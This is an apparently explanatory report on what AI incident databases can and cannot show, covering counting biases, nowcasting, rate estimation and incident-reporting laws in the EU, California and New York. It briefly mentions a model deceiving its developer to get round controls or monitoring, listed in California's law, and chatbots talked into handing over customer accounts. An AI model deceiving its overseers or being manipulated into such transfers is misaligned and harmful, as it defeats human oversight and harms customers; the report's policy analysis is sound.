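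Malicious use has kept growing since both studies. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that such incidents had risen eightfold since 2022. Malicious use made up 35% of all incidents in an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, but 57% of those reported in 2025. In the June 2026 export that Giudici and colleagues used, its share had reached 38%, and discrimination and toxicity had dropped to 16%. Malicious use and misinformation together came to 51%, so the claim in Rao and colleagues' introduction, which was wrong for January 2025, had become true.

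Differences in labelling again explain part of the apparent rise. An undated page on the AI Incident Database site shows MIT's labels for 988 incidents, with 283 under malicious use. Rao and colleagues' 22% of 869 is about 190. If the larger set were the smaller one plus 119 newer incidents, more than three quarters of the additions would have to be malicious use, well above the 57% for 2025. The upward trend is real, since it also appears within MIT's own labels, but comparing the 22% with the 38% is not a reliable way to measure it.

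The mix of recorded harms also depends on the source. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of millions of English and Chinese news items and grouped relevant reports into 54,386 incidents. Using MIT's subdomains, they put 18% under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm and 12% under fraud and scams. In the AIID, by contrast, fraud and scams dominate the malicious-use domain and cyberattacks are rare. RiskNet's automated labels are rough, however. On a test set, the classifier's F1 score for subdomains, which penalises both wrong and missing labels, was only 0.58 out of 1.

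### Error or foresight

The researchers' 18% for socioeconomic and environmental harm is a share of mentions in the repository, not a prediction that 18% of harms would be of that kind, so the mismatch is not an error. A framework usually lists a rare risk and a common one once each. MIT's taxonomy also splits socioeconomic and environmental harm into six subdomains and malicious use into three, so there are more kinds of the former to list. Similarly, the retailer's own risk register might have one line for wrong refund answers and five for the ways a warehouse can catch fire, without the retailer expecting fires to be more common.

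Risk also includes severity, so a framework can reasonably cover an unlikely disaster at length. A count of incidents, however, gives a scam advert the same weight as a fatal crash.

The developers' shares aren't forecasts either. Someone who uploads a model knows how it performs on tests but may not know who will download it. Rao and colleagues suggest that malicious use is hard to foresee because it depends on unpredictable people. Hugging Face and the AIID also cover different technologies. Language models make up 62% of Hugging Face, whereas Booth reports that the AIID's most frequently cited systems before 2023 included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. A developer writing a language model's card has no reason to mention that a self-driving car might fail to detect a cyclist.

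A model card for a model that can clone voices should still list fraud as a risk, because the developer knows about the capability and news outlets have already reported the misuse.

Rao and colleagues interpret the researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm as "forward-looking". Drawing on Velázquez and colleagues, they argue that systemic harms take longer to appear and that news outlets are less likely to report them, because their effects are slow and hard to trace. These are two explanations that should be considered separately. If the harms haven't happened yet, the databases should eventually record them, which would show that the researchers had foresight. But the databases may never include harms that are already happening if journalists don't cover them as events, even if the researchers are right.

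The second explanation has decent support. Li and colleagues note that the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, which leaves little room for harms that build up over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives a similar explanation for why its records contain more about malicious exploitation than about growing dependency or subtle persuasion. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker showed no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year, a count that could be much the same whether AI was destroying thousands of jobs or none.

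Incident data can neither confirm nor refute researchers' predictions that AI will lower wages or strain electricity supplies. Testing those predictions requires figures for wages and electricity.

Human–computer interaction offers a slightly better test, because overreliance on a chatbot can build up slowly and still end in an event that a journalist can report. Researchers placed 7% of the risks they identified in this domain when it made up 2% of incidents. Booth reports that such incidents, including cases of delusions linked to chatbots, rose in 2025, while misinformation and discrimination incidents fell. Researchers seem to have anticipated this rise, but the domain still accounted for only 42 of the 1,498 incidents as of June 2026.

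With deepfake fraud, by contrast, researchers were documenting a harm that had already begun. Rao and colleagues quote a risk from the repository about AI-generated images of people who don't exist, which describes these fake identities as "already being used in malicious activities". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) argues more generally that research on AI harms tends to lag behind deployment and so leads to reactive fixes. Researchers may well have been early on overreliance and late on fraud. The repository has grown by more than three quarters since Rao and colleagues used it, and the newer entries may have a different balance.

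Testing foresight properly requires dated predictions, and the closest available test is Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of AI incidents with the risks companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires listed companies to report risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, they could check the filings in force before the event and the next one after it. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in any of these filings. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 62% of system failures, but for only 1% of what the study calls social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power.

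The purpose of the filings probably explains the gap. A company has to disclose what could cost its investors money, and harm spread across the public seldom leads to a lawsuit. Allmendinger and colleagues can't rule out that some companies faced such costs and failed to disclose them. Missing records can't explain the gap, because these social harms, unlike most slow harms, were recorded in the databases.

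The share of incidents whose risk type the company had not disclosed beforehand fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become better at anticipating harm, because a company that warns of every type of risk will have warned of whatever happens. In a sample of matches between incidents and disclosed risks, almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies that supplied the AI system had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed someone else's system, such as a retailer that buys its chatbot.

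## What incident records can and cannot show

The percentages compared so far are shares of records, and most failures are never recorded. The proportion that is recorded depends on the type of failure, who it harms and what journalists are covering that year. A team that infers a trend or ranking from a database without allowing for this can easily conclude the reverse of what is true.

### From an event to a record

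Suppose the retailer's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a kettle she has opened, and the shop then refuses to take it back. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event like this and a public database:

1. Someone has to detect the harm. The customer may conclude that she misread the policy.
2. Someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. She may think she was chatting to an employee.
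3. Evidence has to survive. She may not have kept a screenshot.
4. The evidence has to reach somebody who reports it, such as a journalist.
5. The database has to pick up the report.
6. The event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

An event must pass all six filters to reach the database, so the losses multiply. If each filter let through half the events that reached it (an invented figure), only one event in 64 would be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues rate the odds of being recorded as good for a US chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral, or for a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. They rate the odds as poor for a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, where nobody can afford to sue and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. The odds are probably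 also poor for a refused refund on a kettle.

Companies struggle to detect incidents even inside their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, which some other high-risk industries collect routinely.

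The later filters depend on the press and a small group of volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, and *The Agent Incident Registry*, which catalogues failures of AI agents, cautions that its counts depend on who publishes. Records may also lack any account from the people harmed. In the child-related incidents that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers, every account comes from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, rather than from a child.

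Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public interest in AI brings more reports to the AIID, but routine use makes each failure less newsworthy. It guesses that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the extra attention.

The database can also influence news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about a "study" that had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. A story like that may well prompt readers to notice and submit more cases.

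### Missing causes and technical details

*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared the fields of the AIID, AIAAIC and a third database, Where in the World Is AI? It found that the fields concentrated on sector and location and failed to capture critical information about causes, impacts and responses. More broadly, it criticized the databases for relying on observable traits, which made the underlying factors hard to find. An investigator looking for those factors might need the system's inputs and outputs, training data, weights and a log of when it was retrained. AIAAIC has since added columns for consequences and responses, but these can hold only what the news coverage contains.

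One AIID record concerns a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) prints the record's description beside two of the news reports behind it. The description and one headline report 24 workers hospitalised, while the other headline reports 54 treated, so the scale of the harm depends on what one counts. The description doesn't state whether the robot misjudged its grip, failed to see the can or found it in the wrong place. A manager at another warehouse would want to know, because each cause would need a different fix.

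Adding a cause label to an incident record may not help much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The recorded cause is "distributional bias", which gives a developer little to act on.

Paeth and colleagues, who draw on seven years of editing the AIID, distinguish facts that editors can't get from facts that nobody can get. A developer usually knows which model was running, even if the news reports don't name it. But a customer may have supplied the text that the model was working from, and logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Laws that force companies to report would therefore fill only some of the gaps. Even with better documents, it isn't always possible to tell whether the AI caused the harm. The editors advise recording the uncertainty. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy on the AIID site does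 this by marking each annotation as "known" or "potential".

### Dates and the counting problem

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not date the start of the incident because they could not establish when the faulty components entered the decision process. The end is also unclear, because many of the children went into foster care. They also saw a case for counting each family's ordeal as a separate incident. The AIID has a single record for the scandal, so a plot of incidents by year shows it as one point, even though it lasted years and helped bring down a government.

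Repeated failures are hard to count. Some crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot have their own AIID records, while another record covers a regulator's investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents. News reports often group such crashes without the details an editor needs to separate them. The AIID's "variant" category offers a way to log repeats with little effort, but Sidhu and colleagues still list as open questions when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats count once or many times, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments. Editors also match new reports to existing records by hand, which Russo and colleagues point out can lead to inconsistent judgements.

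Some records have no identifiable victim. In one, YouTube's recommendations allegedly directed videos about election fraud to the viewers already most sceptical of the result. Paeth and colleagues include such cases because harm to society matters, but say these cases are perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

The choice of unit can change a total enormously. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AIID returned 12 matches for the same year, but a language model's count of the harm in them was between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the records described problems across whole platforms.

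### Why more records may not mean more danger

Even with perfect counting rules, the number of records would mix three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × chance that an incident becomes a record

Exposure is how much people use the system, measured in a unit that suits it, such as miles for a car or conversations for a chatbot. The figures below are invented and describe shop chatbots across a whole country.

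| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harmful errors per million conversations | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful errors | 200 | 300 |
| Chance that an error becomes a record | 10% | 10% |
| Records | 20 | 30 |

Use has tripled and the error rate has halved, so the number of records has gone up by half. A consumer regulator might care most that 100 more customers came to harm. But the retailer's team is deciding whether to put a chatbot in front of its own customers, so it needs the rate per conversation, which has improved. Somebody who saw only the number of records would miss that improvement and might think that chatbots were getting worse.

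If journalists lost interest in Year 2 and the chance of a record fell to 5%, there would be only 15 records, a quarter fewer than in Year 1, even though harm had risen by half.

Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be recorded than others, so counts can't rank them. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 records in the AIID, while the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Even those complaints are probably a small fraction of the total, since surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Fatal driverless-car crashes, by contrast, almost always make the news, so ranking the two harms by number of records would reflect news coverage as much as danger.

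### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Health agencies have long worked with case reports that arrive late and cover an unknown share of infections. They sometimes use nowcasting, which estimates from past delays how many recent cases have yet to be reported. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) gives the example of dengue haemorrhagic fever in Thailand, where the health ministry received 75% of case reports within ten weeks of infection. If 30 reports had arrived ten weeks after a given week, a simple nowcast would estimate the true figure for that week to be 40.

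Abraham and colleagues applied this approach to the AIID. They corrected for reporting delays, divided by a measure of exposure where they had one, and, for deepfakes, used Google searches to adjust for public attention. They then used statistical models and fixed rules to sort the months into phases. The full scheme has six phases, from no evidence of a harm to harm that controls have made rare. The phases in between include rare occurrence, rapid expansion, and "endemic" harm, which persists at a steady level.

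The gap between an event and its report averaged 170 days for driverless cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Nowcasting can correct for late reports but not for incidents that nobody reports, which are the larger problem with AI.

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where the results can be checked, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to disclose their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 (1 would be a perfect match). Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The phase rules, applied to each series separately, put both in the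 same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance.

A news-based count can mislead, as the case of the robotaxi company Cruise shows. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the AIID's signal for driverless cars rose slightly because the suspension was news.

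The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its vehicle incidents include some from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, neither of which belongs in the Californian figures. It also recorded at most four vehicle incidents a month, so random variation would weaken the match even if journalists picked collisions at random. But these problems don't account for agreement this close to chance, and the data on other AI systems is worse than the data on cars.

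AIID incidents per million miles driven in California fell slightly between December 2020 and November 2024, while raw counts stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the incidents resulted from growing use rather than growing danger. However, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance, so it mainly illustrates how to adjust incident counts for mileage and is weak evidence about the cars themselves.

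Nobody has an official count or the equivalent of a mileage figure for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of stars on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and gave older stars less weight. The adjusted risk rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. They found a lasting shift from low to high risk under all of the many settings they tested, although one variation moved the date of the shift to September 2021.

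A star shows that a programmer liked a project, not that anyone used it to make a deepfake, and this matters most for the latest figures. The AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, the most in any period identified in the study. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger really subsided. The years since 2022 are classed as "endemic mitigated" under the six-phase scheme but "endemic unmitigated" under the simpler one in their main analysis, and a policymaker would respond quite differently to each label.

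Abraham and colleagues sensibly conclude that models of this kind are inadequate for judging risk, and propose that expert panels declare the phase, using the models as one input. They tried this for driverless cars by reading AIID reports, and picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They acknowledge that these are changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. They also picked the events themselves, in the same paper that analyses the Californian data, so nobody has yet shown that an independent panel would do as well.

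### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try only to determine from incident records whether a particular harm became more or less common per use between two periods, not to recover a full history. An analyst begins with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" For the retailer, the question might be "Among customers who ask the chatbot about refunds, how many receive the wrong terms each month?"

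The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period from the best evidence available, preferably an official register, then a combination of partial sources, then expert opinion. If experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The trend is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. Simulations that vary the estimates within their margins of error give a probability for each label.

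| Harm | Harm data | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes, US, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 | 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating |
| Chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, US, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | 4 million to 12 million conversations | Mitigating |
| Deepfake investment scams, US, 2024 to 2025 | 48,000 to 73,000 complaints of investment fraud of all kinds | No usable figure | Unclassifiable |
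| Data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, two years to October 2025 | 117 to 50 breaches of all kinds, in a shifting sample | No usable figure | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, US | A few documented cases a year | Rising at an unknown rate | Unclassifiable |

The driverless-car result is the strongest, and it closely resembles the invented chatbot example above. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash figures come from mandatory reports to the US road safety regulator, but the 2025 mileage is estimated from Waymo's share of all driverless miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using either one alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below the earlier 9.4.

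The self-harm estimate is much less reliable. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published tests of how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations on the subject. From those tests, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. They then multiplied the two sets of figures, applying both to every chatbot in the US.

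The harm estimate is therefore estimated exposure times OpenAI's failure rate, and the estimated improvement per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If real conversations go worse than the tests, or if companion chatbots popular with teenagers haven't improved, the estimated trend could be wrong. In the simulations, "mitigating" has a probability of only 58.6%, and that figure doesn't account for the possibility that the tests are unrepresentative. The incident databases contributed almost nothing except a minimum, which was far too low to affect the estimate.

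The method compares two periods because a constant reporting bias cancels out. If one in a thousand harms is recorded each year, twice as many records means twice as many harms. But the share that gets recorded can change. In the case of the Cruise suspension, coverage rose just as collisions fell. An analyst who uses news-based counts therefore has to argue each time that coverage stayed steady.

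Malicious use is the largest category in MIT's labels for the AIID, but its rate is the hardest to estimate, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and victims seldom report attacks that fail.

### What a team can take from a record

A well-supported record can prove that a failure is possible. One confirmed case of someone talking a support chatbot into handing over an account is enough to show the retailer's team that it can happen, however unusual the case was. A record with "allegedly" in its title is a reason to look further rather than proof.

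A record with good sources can also show how a failure unfolded, including what the attacker asked for, what the chatbot did, and who noticed. One court filing with a transcript may be more useful for this than a hundred short news items. Once somebody has removed the duplicates and general articles, records can set a minimum for the amount of harm, but not a maximum. If the retailer found no record of a chatbot misquoting a refund policy, it could infer almost nothing about whether its own chatbot will.

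Incident records alone can't show a rate or which of two risks is greater. The retailer can calculate a rate for refund errors from its own system because it knows how many conversations take place there. If the team checks 500 randomly chosen refund answers and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such answers are wrong. The same check would reveal little about account hijacking, because ordinary customers don't attempt it. To assess that risk, the team needs to know what an attacker would try, and a detailed record of an earlier hijack is a good source for this.

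## What reporting rules would add to the records

A company whose support chatbot handed over a customer's account can look up what the attacker typed, what permissions the chatbot had and which check failed, but a journalist writing about the case usually can't. Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could reveal such details, and the European Union, California and New York have each passed one. But none of these laws would normally require anyone to report the hijacking that the retailer's team most needs to read about.

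### Who has to report, and how fast

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to report any "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the outcomes that meet the Act's definition: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

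California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four "critical safety incidents":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
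- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to tell the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the fourth event can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. The theft of a model's weights, for example, doesn't trigger one until someone has been hurt as a result.

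New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The amended Act adopts California's definition instead, but sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

A refund chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU Act, so neither a wrong answer nor a hijacked account would be reportable under that law. The chatbot may well run on a frontier model, but a stolen shop account would fall below the reporting thresholds for those models because it doesn't kill anyone. If the hijacker saw personal data, the company would probably have to notify a data protection authority under EU privacy law, but the notice would mainly cover the data and the people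 affected. The thresholds also exclude most deepfake scams.

Events that a law was meant to cover can go unreported if its wording is too loose or too narrow. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries and found examples of both. When the US road safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problems it had disputed. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. SB 53 gives developers similar discretion, because the developer is the first to judge whether a deception "materially" increased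 the risk.

### What the Omnibus changed in Europe

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An independent guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the delay as 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Counted from the original dates, the obligations would start in December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second.

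Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so its starting date has probably moved in practice along with the high-risk requirements. This isn't certain, because the article is in the Act's chapter on market surveillance, not the one on high-risk requirements. A provider with a product already on sale should check the starting dates in the amended Article 113 before assuming that it has another year.

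The Omnibus may have changed who receives incident reports for some systems. Article 73 directs reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. However, the Omnibus gives new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In the Commission's original proposal, those powers covered systems whose maker had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office could therefore receive reports about a hiring tool that a company built on its own model, while reports about a hiring tool built on someone else's model would still go to the national authority.

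The European Commission has also been slow to finalise its guidance on Article 73. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on the draft guidance and template until 7 November 2025. In a summary titled *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the drafts, so a provider should look for a final text before relying on the drafts' definitions.

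Two groups of incidents are reported through other channels. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55, which the draft guidance doesn't cover. Financial firms already report major IT failures under a separate EU law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that these firms must file an additional AI Act report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan decisions. A bank would report its other AI failures to its financial regulator on a form meant for IT failures in general.

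### What a report would contain

The Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields match Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of these models.

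Two other lists have no legal force of their own. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and is meant as a benchmark for many countries. It builds on the OECD's older scheme for classifying AI systems, which has five groups: people and planet, economic context, data and input, model, and task and output. In 2025, Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed the other list, which gives components for a mandatory reporting system.

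| | Commission's template for general-purpose models | OECD's criteria | CSET's components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Chain of events and root cause, including inputs, outputs and any safeguard that failed | None of the five older groups is about cause | No separate component, though technical data and context may reveal it |
| System details | The model and its part in the incident | Data and input, model, task and output | Technical data |
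| Harm | The harm and who suffered it | The four types of harm in the OECD's definition of an incident | Type of incident, nature and severity of harm, people and organisations affected |
| Context | Dates, the developer's response, any related pattern of near misses | Economic context, people and planet | Surrounding circumstances |

The Commission's template is the best of these for recording causes. News reports about the Amazon warehouse robot and the bear repellent did not establish the cause, but someone completing a form like this one would have to. For a hijacked chatbot, the same fields would record the attacker's wording and the check that failed. However, only developers of the largest models use this template, and they may not know what permissions each business customer gave its chatbot.

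California's SB 53 requires far less. The Office of Emergency Services has to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can supply all four without explaining why the incident happened. Such a report might be no more useful to another company than an AIID record, or even less useful, since an AIID record at least links to its sources.

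Short deadlines also limit detail. Few companies can establish a root cause within two days, so Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Wei and Heim think a phased approach like this may suit severe AI incidents. The second report would then contain most of what other practitioners could learn.

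Even a thorough second report comes from one company, but the facts about an AI incident tend to be spread among several. Aviation has dealt with this problem by collecting reports from many sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed.

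When a refund chatbot makes a mistake, the developer knows the model, the retailer knows the chatbot's permissions and the policy pages, and the customer knows what the mistake cost. Customers will mostly report these mistakes to the retailer. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported product problems went to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government body, with some reporting to more than one. The retailer could therefore end up with a better record of refund errors than anyone else, and none of these laws would require it to share that record.

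### What happens after filing

Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven design choices. Applied to two of the laws and to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which many people regard as the gold standard for voluntary reporting, they look like this:

| Design choice | Article 73 | SB 53 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mostly accountability | Mostly accountability | Learning |
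| Who reports to whom | Provider to regulator | Developer to emergency agency | Aviation staff to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Safety, and security breaches that injure people | Safety |
| Stage of harm | Harm has occurred | Harm has occurred, except for some deception | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Authority knows who reported | Authority knows who reported | NASA removes the identity |
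| What follows | Regulatory action | Review and yearly summary | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |

Under Article 73, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and must notify the Commission. The article doesn't oblige anyone to publish the report or to write advice for other companies based on it. The Commission's draft guidance explains how to file a report.

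California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The retailer might learn that several developers had reported a type of incident, but not which safeguard failed, because aggregation is meant to remove that sort of detail. So regulators could build up excellent records while the public databases still depend on the press.

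In industries with mature reporting, a report leads to investigation and analysis, then to a change in the system, then to checks on whether the change worked. Wei and Heim find that this cycle isn't yet mature in AI. Combining the reports could also be difficult. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and AI developers already have separate recipients for their reports in Brussels, the EU's member states, California and New York.

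### How aviation turned reports into warnings

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The retailer likewise gets no warning when another shop fixes a fault in its chatbot without disclosing it.

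The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, took over running it. The process has changed little since:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may telephone the reporter to fill in gaps.
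3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return a strip from the form to the reporter as proof of filing.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter discusses some of them for working crews.

If the FAA later discovers the violation on its own, it will generally waive the penalty for a reporter who can prove they filed within ten days, as long as the mistake was inadvertent. It also can't use the report as evidence. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

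ASRS has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing safety information that no other source had. They attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's early consultation with the industry. The telephone call in step 2 probably also helped, whereas an AIID editor working from a news story seldom has a witness to call.

The railways copied the model with much less success. NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for the US rail regulator, with much the same promise of confidentiality. But only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

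Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better. Developers compete fiercely and guard the technical details that others would need to learn from. Their models cause harm in many industries, and AI has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other schemes. Pilots also have a licence to lose, so a regulator can offer them something valuable in return for a report. An engineer who knows why a chatbot failed has no licence and is more likely to worry about their employer, which a waiver like the FAA's wouldn't restrain.

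### Learning and liability

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them, but few systems do both well. A company that expects a fine for what it reports will report as little as the law allows. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, so that the other side in a lawsuit couldn't demand them. That figure measures stated intentions rather than actual reporting. Fear of lawsuits can also reduce the available evidence, since some firms respond by keeping fewer records.

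The case for liability has some quantitative support. Laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. If so, the public benefited even when no other company read the reports.

Europe has tried to reduce the conflict. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure developers a little, but it protects them much less than the FAA's waiver does, because a regulator can still investigate what they report.

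Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, makes a similar distinction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It separates formal notification of a government body from a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The description of that exchange doesn't mention businesses that only deploy a model, such as the retailer, which would need to be part of it.

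Separate systems seem right, and which one matters more depends on who needs it. The retailer would gain most from a confidential account of another company's hijacked chatbot, with that company's name removed. Someone denied a loan because of a faulty model needs the lender's name and a regulator who can act on it.

### Whether to include near misses

If a fraudster persuades a chatbot to start an account transfer and an employee stops it, the logs contain nearly everything they would after a successful hijacking. The company also has less reason to hide the event, because nobody lost anything. Such near misses are probably far more common than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody has comparable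 figures for AI, and the ratio could be very different for a chatbot.

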